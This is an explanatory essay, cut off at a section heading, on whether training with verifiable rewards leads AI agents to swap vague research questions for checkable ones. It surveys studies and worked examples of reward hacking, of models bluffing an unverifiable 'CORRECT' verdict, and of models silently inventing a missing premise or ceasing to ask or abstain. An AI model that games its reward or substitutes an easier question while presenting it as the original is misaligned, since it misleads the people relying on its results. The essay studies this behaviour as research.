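# Does training on checkable answers teach AI agents to narrow open research questions?

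## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by having a program check each answer and using the result as the reward. Developers apply it mainly to mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, where such a program is fairly easy to write, and it has made models markedly better at them. AI agents are language models that can run commands, write code and carry out experiments over many steps. People now give them research questions, even though these seldom come with a checking program. According to one argument about the side effects of RLVR, an agent trained heavily this way will replace a vague research goal with a narrower one whose answer it can check.

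One example of an open research question is whether a language model's personality divides into independent parts. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small body of chosen text, can make a model more formal, more cheerful or more cautious. It would be useful to know whether a developer could change each trait without changing the others. But the question doesn't specify what would settle it. One researcher might call two traits independent when the changes they make to the model's weights point in unrelated directions. Another would want to talk to the cheerful model and see whether it had become less cautious. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) examines a closely related question, whether the directions inside a model that correspond to different personas form one structured space, and treats few dimensions as a good indicator that they do. Choosing that indicator is reasonable, but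 it is already a decision about what counts as an answer.

A version of the question that anyone can check is whether fine-tuning the model on formal text raises the share of its words that come from a prewritten list of formal words. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that measured traits in essentially this way. The researcher who graded the agent's paper called the measure potentially circular, because training on text typical of a trait and then counting words typical of that trait could inflate the apparent effect.

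### How RLVR works

*Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training openly available language models, introduced the name RLVR. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to that paper and to DeepSeekMath, from the same year. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models mostly took its reward from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR replaces that second model with a verifier, a fixed procedure that decides whether an answer is correct.

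In *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes puzzle generators together with the programs that check the answers. One of these generators produces a grid of numbers, and the task is to find the path from the top left corner to the bottom right whose numbers have the smallest sum, moving only right or down. For a grid with the rows 2 7 3 1, 5 1 8 4, 3 6 2 9 and 1 4 7 2, the smallest sum is 24.

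Training begins with this prompt. The model writes several answers, each with some reasoning followed by a number in a marked place. The verifier extracts the number, computes the true minimum, and returns 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise. An update then adjusts the model's weights to make the answers that earned 1 more probable and those that earned 0 less probable, and training moves on to another prompt. An answer that always steps to the lower-valued neighbouring square arrives at 25 and earns 0, the same as a guess of 900. Because the verifier checks only the number, bad reasoning that happens to end in 24, the true minimum, earns 1.

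Over the whole training set, the update tries to maximise

J(π) = E[ v(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y is an answer that the model π writes to it, v(x, y) is the verifier's score, and E is the average over prompts and answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, the model as it stood when this stage of training began. The number β sets the price of moving. In *Tulu 3* a correct answer scored 10 and anything else 0, and the training set held 29,946 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half of them instructions with a constraint that a program could test. A lower β let the model drift further, and more drift typically meant lower average scores across the full set of evaluations.

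The penalty is averaged over the training prompts, so it restrains the model on those prompts, but nothing in the formula directly restrains the model's behaviour on a vague research goal that isn't in the training set.

How does the update decide which answers did well? A reward of 1 means little on a prompt that the model nearly always gets right. Training methods therefore often subtract a baseline from the reward, which, as *Sparsity Curse* (2026) explains, makes the estimated direction of improvement less noisy. *Tulu 3* used an older algorithm, PPO, in which an extra model learns to predict how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which most RLVR systems use according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), drops the extra model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and takes their average as the baseline. *Adaptive Ability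 Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the calculation, in which each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model gives four answers to the grid puzzle: 24, 25, 25 and 31. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If three of the four were correct, each correct answer would get only about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the verifier's score contributes nothing to the update. GRPO only ranks answers against one another under whatever verifier the developer supplied, so the advantages can't show whether the question was a poor one to ask.

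Sources disagree about how much a verifier guarantees. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) claims that a model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker. But *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* warns that hand-designed reward functions tend to be vulnerable to reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, such as exploiting a weak test. *Tulu 3* also reports cases of over-optimisation on its prompts with testable constraints. Even if a proof checker cannot be tricked, it certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement. It does not check whether that statement captures what the mathematician wanted to know, and the argument about narrowing starts from that gap.

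The need for a verifier also shapes the training questions. He and colleagues removed topics that did not suit rule-based checking. To remove vague questions, they then had a language model judge whether each one gave complete context and an unambiguous goal. They started with about 100 keywords and eight puzzle generators for each, and ended with 418 generators.

### Ill-defined questions and unsolved ones

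Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has been unproven since 1742. But it is clear what would count as a proof, and a computer could check one line by line if it were written in a formal language. By contrast, an agent can produce an answer to the personality question in an afternoon, but it is hard to tell whether it really answers the question.

Herbert Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) gave the classic account of the difference between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Simon listed six marks of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, along with a mechanical way to apply it. The other five concern the search. They require that the solver can represent the possible states, the moves between them and all the relevant knowledge in advance, that this representation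 matches the real world, and that the amount of computation is practicable. Proving theorems in formal logic has the first mark once a mechanical proof checker exists. It already had this mark in 1973, although Simon noted that theorem-proving programs usually failed on difficult theorems. Designing a house lacks it, because the client names a budget and a number of rooms, but the architect begins with no definite test that a finished design must pass. The range of possible materials is also wide, and Simon's examples include ice and camel hides.

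Simon's first mark comes close to describing what RLVR needs. A question is ill-defined when it does not specify what would count as an answer, regardless of its difficulty. By this definition, an unsolved conjecture can serve as an RLVR task, at least in principle. A model's record on such conjectures is good evidence of its mathematical ability but very little evidence of how it handles vague goals.

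Simon thought the boundary fluid, and went further than this usage does. Even theorem proving did not satisfy his full list, because a good solver may bring in an idea from outside the original formulation. The personality question also falls somewhere along the scale. Kirgis and colleagues call the research problem "well-defined" in one place, and they specified three things the agent should produce, including at least one test of a behaviour it had not directly trained for. But they left the agent to choose the traits, the measures and the standard of evidence.

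### Operationalisation and substitution

Most good research narrows its question, so narrowing is not a fault in itself. Simon thought that almost all problems start out ill-structured and become well structured only as someone prepares them for a solver. In his example, an architect turns "design a house" into "design a heating system that keeps the rooms at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside", which an engineer can solve. Simon saw a risk that the pieces would be handled without enough regard for one another, so that a later decision undoes an earlier one or the architect never thinks of some requirement. Skill in organising the whole job partly protects against this. A skilled architect divides the house into parts that depend on one another as little as possible, and settles general matters such as style early, so that they constrain every part.

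Operationalisation means choosing a measurable stand-in for a concept, giving reasons for the choice, and staying ready to revise it. Substitution means answering the checkable version of a question and presenting or treating the result as an answer to the original. An old example from chess shows how close the two can be. No computer of Simon's day could work out the best move, so programs maximised an approximate score for the position, which was a sensible stand-in. But Simon pointed out that one could also define an approximate kind of "chess" in which winning means maximising the score, and a program that does well at that may still lose the actual game.

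An observer may be unable to tell the two apart for quite a while. A usable test is whether the researcher states the narrowing, justifies it, and revises it when it fails.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) is an example of a more careful narrowing of the personality question. Its researchers listed 240 traits and wrote pairs of instructions for them, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. They scored the responses from 0 to 100 for how strongly each showed the trait, and kept only the traits for which enough of the instructions made a large difference to the score. They then computed a direction inside the model for each remaining trait and looked for the main dimensions along which these directions varied. One can still doubt that this captures what people mean by personality, but the researchers tested each trait, and could reject it, before drawing conclusions from it.

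In the example of the list of formal words, an agent might state its measure and argue that vocabulary is part of style. This is acceptable so far. A reviewer then points out that the count would rise even if the model merely added "furthermore" to its usual answers. An agent engaged in operationalisation would now change the measure, perhaps by asking readers to rate formality without knowing which model wrote what. If the agent keeps the count and still claims to have found a separable part of the model's personality, that is substitution. The agent could also keep the count and report only that the share of listed words rose. This is honest and therefore not substitution, but it brings the original question no closer to an answer.

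Substitution also differs from reward hacking, which requires a score to exploit and can happen on a task whose goal is clear. An agent can substitute one question for another even when nobody is scoring its work.

### The four links

With these terms the claim comes apart into four links:

1. Much of the training that agents receive uses tasks with checkable answers.
2. This training rewards a habit of narrowing questions to a checkable version, or causes such a habit to spread beyond the training tasks.
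3. The habit appears when agents get ill-defined research goals.
4. The habit makes the research worse.

Published training recipes are relevant to link 1. For example, *Tulu 3* uses only checkable tasks in its RLVR stage. But this is one developer's recipe for one stage, and it doesn't show how today's agents in general are trained.

Link 2 calls for theory on its first half and controlled training experiments on its second. If a developer pairs a vague prompt with a narrow test, the reward can directly favour narrowing, and the theoretical task is to work out under what conditions it does. In data like that of He and colleagues, the filter has removed the vague prompts, so the reward cannot favour narrowing directly. A habit of narrowing could then arise only by generalisation, if a model trained on thousands of clear questions came to treat unclear ones as clear. To detect this, an experimenter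 has to test the model on questions unlike its training questions, both before and after training.

Case reports and benchmark tests bear on link 3. They can show that agents narrow their questions, and how often, but not why. An agent might narrow a question because the scientific papers in its original training text do so, or because it was told to finish a manuscript by a deadline. Someone could therefore accept links 1 and 3 and still reject the claim. Studies of transfer, which measure how training on one kind of task changes performance on another, are the natural way to connect link 2 to link 3.

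Evidence for link 4 has to come from judgements of quality, most convincingly from people who know the question well. It also needs a comparison, because human researchers routinely narrow their questions too, and a paper on a narrow question may be better than one that kept the broad question and made no progress.

Researchers sometimes state part of the claim as background. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) write that existing agents "have been heavily trained for well-specified, closed-ended problems". This is link 1, and they cite two earlier works for it, including the paper that introduced GRPO. They also offer it as one reason why agents find it hard to replicate published papers, which requires working out details the papers omit. They do not test this explanation. Their experiment trains an agent on replication tasks and compares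 it with other agents, but a test would have to vary the amount of closed-ended training and check whether replication became harder for agents as it increased.

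## Theory: when reward would favour the checkable version of a question

A small model shows what would have to be true for RLVR to reward narrowing directly, which is the first half of link 2.

### A model with two readings

Suppose a training prompt asks an agent to make a language model write more formally. The agent can take the open reading and work out what formality consists of, or take the checkable reading and raise the share of words that come from a list of formal words. Let h be the probability that it takes the checkable reading. The verifier counts listed words. Suppose agents pass 60% of the time with the checkable reading and 20% of the time with the open reading, which may lead them to work on sentence structure instead. The gap in expected reward is then 0.4.

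In a GRPO group of n answers, on average nh take the checkable reading, and each of those can expect to beat the group's average by (n − 1)/n · (1 − h) times the gap. Multiplying the two gives

expected push = (n − 1) · h(1 − h) · (reward for checkable reading − reward for open reading)

The push acts on the log-odds of the checkable reading, ln(h/(1 − h)). Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) derive this form in *Honesty Is a Race* for a model that chooses between two verdicts, and the same algebra applies to any two-way choice made at the start of an answer. The factor h(1 − h) appears because GRPO compares answers within a group, so it can favour one reading over the other only when the group contains both.

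Suppose an agent starts out narrowing one time in five, and each update changes the log-odds by 5 · h(1 − h) · gap, which here is 2 · h(1 − h).

| Update | h before the update | h(1 − h) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.160 | +0.32 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.191 | +0.38 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.223 | +0.45 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.246 | +0.49 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.246 | +0.49 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.218 | +0.44 |
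| 7 | 0.77 | 0.180 | +0.36 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.145 | +0.29 |

After eight updates the agent narrows 86% of the time. An agent that starts at 1% reaches only about 1.02% after the first update and needs more than fifty updates to reach 50%, because at a 1% rate about 92% of groups of eight answers contain no narrowed answer. So this kind of reward mostly amplifies narrowing that the agent already does.

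GRPO itself has no built-in bias toward the checkable reading, and the reward gap can also run the other way. If the verifier somehow scored the open reading 0.4 higher, the same agent's share of checkable readings would fall from 20% to about 15% in one update.

The model is limited because it treats how to read the question as a single choice made at the start, whereas a research agent may narrow the question gradually, over dozens of decisions about data and measures.

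### Why the gap is usually zero

The main difficulty for the claim is that RLVR prompts are generally closed questions already. On the grid puzzle from the previous section, answering the question as posed and merely satisfying the verifier require exactly the same behaviour. The reward gap between them is therefore zero, and adding more such puzzles does not change h.

The habit could still arise in three ways, none of which is more than a hypothesis at this point.

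Some training tasks may be worded more loosely than their verifier. A programming task might ask for a date parser that handles two-digit years "sensibly", while the hidden tests require 49 to mean 2049 and 50 to mean 1950. A model that applies the usual convention will pass those tests, while one that allows for the possibility that the records are birth dates may fail. Here the gap is positive and the table above applies. A developer could estimate how often this happens by comparing prompts with their tests. Such training might be fairly benign, though, since guessing the convention someone has in mind is often useful.

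Another possibility is that training never rewards asking, declining or reframing. On a closed prompt, a reply that asks for clarification earns 0, while an attempt at an answer earns its success rate on average, say 0.6. The two readings of the question still earn the same reward, but committing to either one earns more than asking. This does no harm on the training prompts, where there is nothing to ask about, but it does if the drop in asking carries over to prompts where asking would be right. Later experiments with unanswerable questions measure a loss of this sort.

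The habit might instead come purely from generalisation, in a model that saw no open prompts during RL. Successful answers to closed prompts settle on a quantity early, compute it and stop. Training reinforces this routine, and no training example penalises it. But the theory doesn't predict whether the model will apply the routine to open prompts or keep treating them as it did before RL.

To first order, an update on one prompt moves the log-odds on another in proportion to the inner product of the two prompts' gradients. A few loosely worded tasks could therefore shift behaviour widely if their gradients point the same way as those of other prompts, but the shift would stay local if the gradients were unrelated. Nobody appears to have measured this between coding tasks and research questions. Bottman and Oblomkov measured it between two kinds of item within one task and found nearly full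 carry-over, but they also cite work in which updates on different tasks were almost orthogonal.

### What Bottman and Oblomkov found about bluffing

Bottman and Oblomkov study bluffing, so their results apply only by analogy to recasting questions. But they test a version of the two-readings formula by training models on both sides of a predicted threshold.

The model must say whether a Python function is correct. It can answer BUGGY and supply a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm this. It can also answer CORRECT, which no finite set of tests can confirm. The reward is r for a confirmed counterexample, b for CORRECT without any check, and 0 otherwise, so answering CORRECT on a buggy function is a bluff that always earns b. Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that are valid before RL. An honest attempt then earns pr on average, so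 a first guess is that the model stays honest when pr/b is above 1. One of the code models had p = 0.735. With b = 0.3 and r = 0.388, an honest attempt earns about 0.285 on average, slightly less than a bluff. Raising r to 0.51 increases that average to about 0.375, which is more than a bluff earns.

This leaves out the programs that really are correct. On those, the reward rightly teaches the model to answer CORRECT, and the lesson spills over onto the buggy ones. With the spillover included, an update makes the model more honest on buggy programs when

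p̃ · r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s · (W_o · c)/(W_t · b)

The symbols are as follows.

- p̃ is the rate of valid counterexamples, averaged over buggy programs with weight h(1 − h), where h is now the probability of answering BUGGY. A program that always gets the same verdict has no weight.
- r is the pay for a valid counterexample and b the pay for an unchecked CORRECT.
- W_t and W_o are the sums of h(1 − h) over the buggy and the correct programs. They measure how undecided the model still is on each.
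- c is how much more CORRECT earns than BUGGY on a correct program, on average. In the code task it equals b.
- s is the coupling, the average carry-over from correct programs to buggy ones, relative to the carry-over among buggy ones. At 0 the two kinds of program don't interact, and at 1 an update moves all verdicts alike.

For the same code model, s was 0.89 and W_o/W_t was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92. In terms of the plain rate p, honesty should rise from the first update only when pr/b is above roughly 2.1. As the model becomes more confident in the correct programs, W_o and κ shrink, and the simpler comparison with 1 applies.

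Besides code, the experiments cover two other settings. Datalog is a simple logic language in which a model must decide whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. The verifier confirms UNDERIVABLE if the model lists everything that does follow and the goal is not on the list. The designers chose to reward an unproved DERIVABLE, so that it has the same role as CORRECT. In the abstention setting, a model answers grade-school mathematics problems or writes "I don't know". A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −λ and abstaining 0. Adding λ to all three gives b = λ for abstaining and r = 1 + λ for a right answer. The sure option here is to abstain, and collapse means the model stops answering problems it can solve.

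The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. Bottman and Oblomkov count a run as surviving if the model still gives the honest verdict on at least 60% of the relevant items at the end, and as collapsed if it does so on at most 20%. "Sharpened" models were first trained with RL that rewarded only valid certificates, which raised p.

| Setting | p before RL | Nearest pr/b at which every run collapsed | Nearest pr/b at which every run survived |
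|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, proofs two levels deep | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, proofs three levels deep | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Abstention on mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse. That is a good result for a prediction with no fitted constants, although many of these figures rest on a single run and the code brackets are wide. GRPO ordinarily subtracts the group average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, but the experiments skip the division. By the paper's calculation, including it would lower the threshold for the first Datalog model from 1 to about 0.77, and no training run has tested this.

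To find out why some runs survived with pr/b below 1, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with probability p. Both offered the same expected reward at the start, but better certificates did not raise the reward under the lottery. At pr/b = 0.95 on the easier Datalog task, all four runs with the checker fell below 50% honest and then climbed back to between 68% and 85%, while all four lottery runs collapsed. Under the checker, the rate of valid certificates had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, enough to give honest attempts a higher expected reward before they died out. For pr/b = 0.92 on the harder task, the researchers used a model of this process to record a prediction in advance that each checker run had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps. None of the three runs recovered, but they ended at 20% to 47% honest, compared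 with almost zero for the lottery.

Just above 1, the spillover appears as a temporary drop in honesty. At 1.25, Qwen's coder fell from 66% honest to 0%, then recovered to 39% by the end of training. Removing the correct programs from training eliminated the drop, and honesty was 92% at step 10. But by step 30 the model called every correct program buggy, whereas before RL it had called 80% of them correct. This run is the paper's closest parallel to an agent trained only on closed prompts, because the model saw only items with one right response and came to give that response everywhere. The parallel is limited because each buggy program still offered a choice between two verdicts with different rewards, while a closed prompt offers no such choice between readings.

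Raising the reward for honesty helped only up to a point. The couplings measured before training implied that, for both code models, a ratio above about 2.2 would lead the models to label correct programs BUGGY too. After 100 steps, the models still called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct at a ratio of 2, but only 45% and 52% at a ratio of 3. Datalog showed almost no such damage, and there the right answer on derivable goals earned more reward, which kept the answers on those goals correct. If the analogy holds, a developer who rewarded questioning the prompt very heavily could expect agents to question clear prompts too.

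The paper also proposes giving a generous reward under the checker until the model's success rate has risen, and only then reducing the reward. One model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then at 0.95 stayed between 89% and 99% honest. On the harder Datalog task, the sharpening phase served as the generous phase. The reward was then set to a ratio of 0.92, calculated from the original success rate. Three runs trained this way never dropped below 67% honest, while three runs trained at that reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%.

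In these experiments the model drifts towards the claim that nobody can check, whereas the argument about narrowing has agents drifting towards what a program can check. The same comparison of payoffs applies to both, and the direction depends on how much the developer rewards work that no program can confirm. Bottman and Oblomkov give the unchecked claim a reward of b. Ordinary RLVR gives no reward for an answer that the verifier can't confirm, so b is 0. If the model can choose between the two, a checkable attempt then has the higher expected reward at any success rate above zero. If a lenient judge gave every open-ended answer 0.5, and checkable answers earned 1 but passed only 40% of the time, the model would drift towards open-ended answers, including empty ones.

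Ill-defined questions also differ from the paper's tasks in having no underlying fact for a model to represent. Every function in the code task either has a bug or doesn't, and every Datalog goal is either derivable or not. The collapsed models seem to have still represented whether a goal was derivable, because a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations before RL still separated derivable from underivable goals after the model had stopped reporting the difference. The paper lists open-ended tasks as untested.

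### Effort and measured tasks

Economists have a much older theory of why people neglect work that isn't measured. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the example of paying teachers by their students' test scores. Standardised tests measure basic skills fairly well but higher-order thinking badly, and critics feared that teachers paid this way would abandon higher-order thinking to teach basic skills.

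Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary willingly works 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how they are split between basic skills and reasoning. The school values the result at the square root of (hours on basic skills × hours on reasoning), which is 20 for an even split. Now the school adds a small bonus for test scores. Only time spent on basic skills earns the bonus, so the teacher spends every hour on them. The value falls to 0, even if the bonus induces the teacher to work 50 hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a result of this form for a building contractor, and conclude that when the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract may pay a flat wage with no incentive.

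The extreme result depends on the tasks being perfect substitutes. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines two tasks as substitutes when effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and as complements when it lowers that cost. If teaching basic skills made reasoning easier to teach, a bonus for test scores could lead teachers to teach more of both. The tasks may also be complements for research agents, because an agent that has learned to run experiments quickly and reliably can try several framings of a question, while a less capable one would have to keep its first.

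Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI agents. Their agent divides a limited budget of effort among several qualities of its output. Let w be a quality's true value to the designer, r its weight in the reward, and λ the degree to which the reward drives behaviour. The agent gives an evaluated quality the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, and an unevaluated one only (1 − λ)w. Suppose there are two qualities with w = 1, one of them evaluated with r = 0.8, and that λ = 0.5, the budget is 100, and quality equals the square root of effort. The agent gives the evaluated quality a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.5, so it puts about 76 units of effort into the first and 24 into the second. The designer would prefer 50 in each. Total quality is 13.6 instead of the 14.1 an even split would give, a much smaller loss than the teacher's.

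Wang and Huang's main result, that unevaluated qualities get too little effort, holds in this example, but one of their corollaries fails. The corollary implies that an evaluated quality also gets too little effort whenever r is below w. Here r is below w, yet effort on that quality rises from 50 to 76. Their index, which uses these weights and is meant to predict distortions before deployment, therefore needs correcting.

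The incentive model fails to describe RLVR in several ways. It assumes an employee who knows the contract and picks the best response to it. Wang and Huang reply that an agent need only behave as if it did. But GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model samples, and the order of events during training affects the result. The checker and the lottery offered the same expected reward at the start of training but produced opposite results, and a single choice based on those expected rewards could not explain the difference.

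*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) offers evidence on the same point from small grid games converted to text, each with a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. When they trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward, the gap between the reward and the hidden score widened. They attribute this to models settling on locally rewarding moves before finding the better policy. In a game about completing laps of a track, GPT-5-mini, with no training on the game, stepped back and forth over a single rewarding tile. It averaged 9.4 in visible reward, while a model that drove laps averaged 24.1, so completing laps was the better strategy even for the visible reward alone.

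The prompts in these games did not state the goal. To test whether this vagueness was to blame, Çağatan and Zhao told one model to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, so a clearer prompt evidently helps a good deal. The score was still well below the 48 that a stronger reasoning model reached without being told, but comparing two different models makes it hard to tell how much of the remaining gap is due to lack of ability.

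The incentive model also doesn't explain what happens once the pay stops. A teacher who loses the bonus can immediately go back to teaching reasoning. An agent given a research question after training receives no reward, so if it narrows the question, it does so out of a habit learned in training. It is also unclear what resource the tasks compete for. A teacher who spends an hour on basic skills has an hour less for reasoning, but a training update on a grid puzzle uses up nothing that a vague question needs. A closed prompt also contains no unmeasured task to neglect, so the gap is again zero. The theory fits best when a single task has both measured and unmeasured parts, as when an agent has a fixed token budget and the reward covers only half of what the prompt requests.

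### Is science too slow to verify?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews scientists and AI researchers on his podcast, argues in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* that verifying a theory can take decades or centuries. He is responding to the many people who expect AI to excel at science because science is verifiable and RL works wherever there is a verifier. For example, Aristarchus's sun-centred system implied that nearby stars should appear to shift over the year. The ancient Athenians dismissed it because they saw no such shift, and Friedrich Bessel first measured one in 1838.

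Patel's other cases are about judging a research programme before its outcome is known. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier postulated an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers postulated another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan didn't exist, and general relativity explained the orbit in 1915. In 1815 William Prout proposed that atomic weights are whole numbers, but chlorine's weight of about 35.5 seemed to contradict this. Scientists took almost a century to discover that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes. Patel concludes that one can't easily build an RL loop for big conceptual advances.

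The argument establishes less than it seems to. Patel concedes that astronomers preferred the sun-centred system before 1838, and attributes this to judgement and heuristics that nobody can fully articulate. But if good judges could tell better theories from worse ones early, their verdicts could serve as a reward even if they couldn't explain them. The verdicts needn't be very reliable. Suppose judges approve of the better theory 55% of the time and the worse one 45% of the time. The gap in the formula for the push is then 0.1, which moves the model in the right direction at a quarter of the strength in the worked example. Neptune and Vulcan are a problem for this reply, because contemporaries had little basis for telling the two apart and the gap would have been close to zero.

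Copernicus is the more troubling case, because a verifier that scored predictions would have quickly favoured the wrong theory. In 1543 his model predicted the positions of the planets less accurately than Ptolemy's, and according to Patel it wasn't simpler either. The gap is negative, so more training makes things worse. A comment under the post draws a better lesson, that in real research people argue about the reward function itself.

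The cases are also a selection of famous hard ones, and some other predictions could be checked much sooner. Astronomers found Neptune soon after Le Verrier calculated where to look, and general relativity could be checked immediately against Mercury's unexplained precession of 43 arcseconds per century. Developers could also train on historical disputes whose outcome is now known, although a model whose training data covers those disputes could recall the outcome instead of working it out.

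Slow verification helps to explain link 1, why training sets contain so few tasks that reward conceptual work. It doesn't establish link 2, because a model that gets no training signal on conceptual questions isn't pushed away from them and may be exactly as good or bad at them as before. Most open research questions also take less time to check than the motion of the Earth did. For example, a reader who knows the subject can object within an afternoon that a count of formal words misses what people mean by personality, but the hard part is getting that objection into the reward.

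## Training experiments with questions that have no answer or lack information

The theory doesn't establish whether training on closed questions changes how a model handles questions that have no answer as posed. Several groups have tested this by giving a model the same flawed questions before and after RLVR, mostly short mathematics problems that lack a necessary fact. After training, the model is usually more likely to answer them. These experiments are the closest there is to a controlled test of link 2, although supplying a missing fact isn't quite the same as narrowing a research goal.

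### How a model fills in a missing fact

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) illustrates the behaviour with a competition problem. Someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number.

This version has one answer. The average equals 602/17, so the remaining numbers can add up to a whole number only if their count is a multiple of 17. When the numbers start at 1, an average near 35 means there were about 70 of them, so 68 must remain from an original 69. The numbers from 1 to 69 add up to 2,415 and the remaining 68 add up to 2,408, so the erased number is 7.

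The unanswerable version leaves out "beginning with 1". Four different sets of numbers now fit.

| Numbers on the board | How many | Erased number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 69 | 69 | 7 |
| 10 to 61 | 52 | 40 |
| 18 to 52 | 35 | 21 |
| 27 to 44 | 18 | 37 |

A model trained with ordinary RLVR wrote that there were 18 numbers, without giving a reason, and correctly calculated from this that the erased number was 37. Perhaps the 17 in the fraction suggested that 17 numbers remained. Only the last row of the table has 18 numbers, so the assumption reduces the question's four answers to one. The model then gave 37 as the answer to the original problem, which is substitution on a very small scale.

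After training that included some unanswerable problems, the same model replied "I don't know", which the scoring counts as correct. But it reasoned that infinitely many combinations fit, when only four do. This error doesn't affect the score, which depends only on the final reply.

A model could also have stated its assumption or asked for the missing fact. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, sort replies to such problems into five kinds and give each a different reward in training. Applied to the blackboard problem, their scheme would look roughly like this:

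| Kind of reply | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a premise silently | "37." | −1.0 |
| Stating an assumption | "Assuming there were 18 numbers, 37." | −0.3 |
| Abstaining | "There isn't enough information to answer." | 0.3 |
| Answering conditionally | "7, 21, 37 or 40, depending on the first number." | 0.6 |
| Asking | "Which number comes first?" | 1.0 |

Of these, only inventing the missing information without saying so is substitution. Tong and colleagues also penalise stating an assumption, which makes sense if a user can supply the missing number. That rule would be bad for a research agent working alone overnight, because operationalising a question is largely a matter of stating an assumption and defending it.

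### Before and after RLVR

Song and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini make problems unanswerable by rewriting them from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition problems. The model could delete a key fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something not in the problem, or remove the question altogether. It could also skip a problem if none of these changes suited it. Two of the researchers checked 300 samples by hand and judged about 87% of the rewrites to be unanswerable. Their agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52), since it can take real mathematical work to tell whether an olympiad problem still has a solution.

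They then trained four models, of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on the original answerable problems. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems called UMWP before training and 8% afterwards. Refusal fell for all four models on all three test sets, one of which held factual questions such as where all aliens live. After training, nine of the twelve refusal rates were 2% or lower.

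The design made refusal easy to unlearn. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know, and the test counted only that reply as a refusal. On the answerable training problems, that reply always earned 0, the lowest possible reward. *TruthRL* (2025) reports the same pattern. Abstention quickly fell to nearly zero under a reward that only separated right answers from everything else, but a fair amount remained when the reward ranked abstaining above a wrong answer.

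In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used a broader definition of abstention to test Tülu 3, whose developers had released versions from after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after RLVR. They gave each version questions from 20 datasets. One of their examples of a question that shouldn't get a direct answer is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. A judge model counted a reply as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out the problem or asked for clarification. Abstention mostly rose in the first two stages and then fell after RLVR.

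This is better evidence for link 2 because the change spread beyond the training tasks. The RLVR stage used mathematics and instructions with testable constraints, while the test questions also covered medicine, moral dilemmas and web searches. But on questions with missing context, which are the closest to the blackboard problem, the sharp drop came during supervised fine-tuning, before any RL. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data contained few such questions. Tülu's training data also included the same kind of questions as one of the test datasets, which may have inflated the abstention that RLVR then reduced.

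Tong and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen3, a newer family of models. They scored replies to 274 problems with a missing premise, giving more credit for asking for the premise or answering conditionally than for plain refusal. Training only on answerable problems cut the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 22.8 to 8.7 and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 29.2 to 5.3. The same training raised the smaller model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, from 37% to 65%. The loss therefore occurs in newer models too, and a general failure of training doesn't explain it.

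### Is RL the cause?

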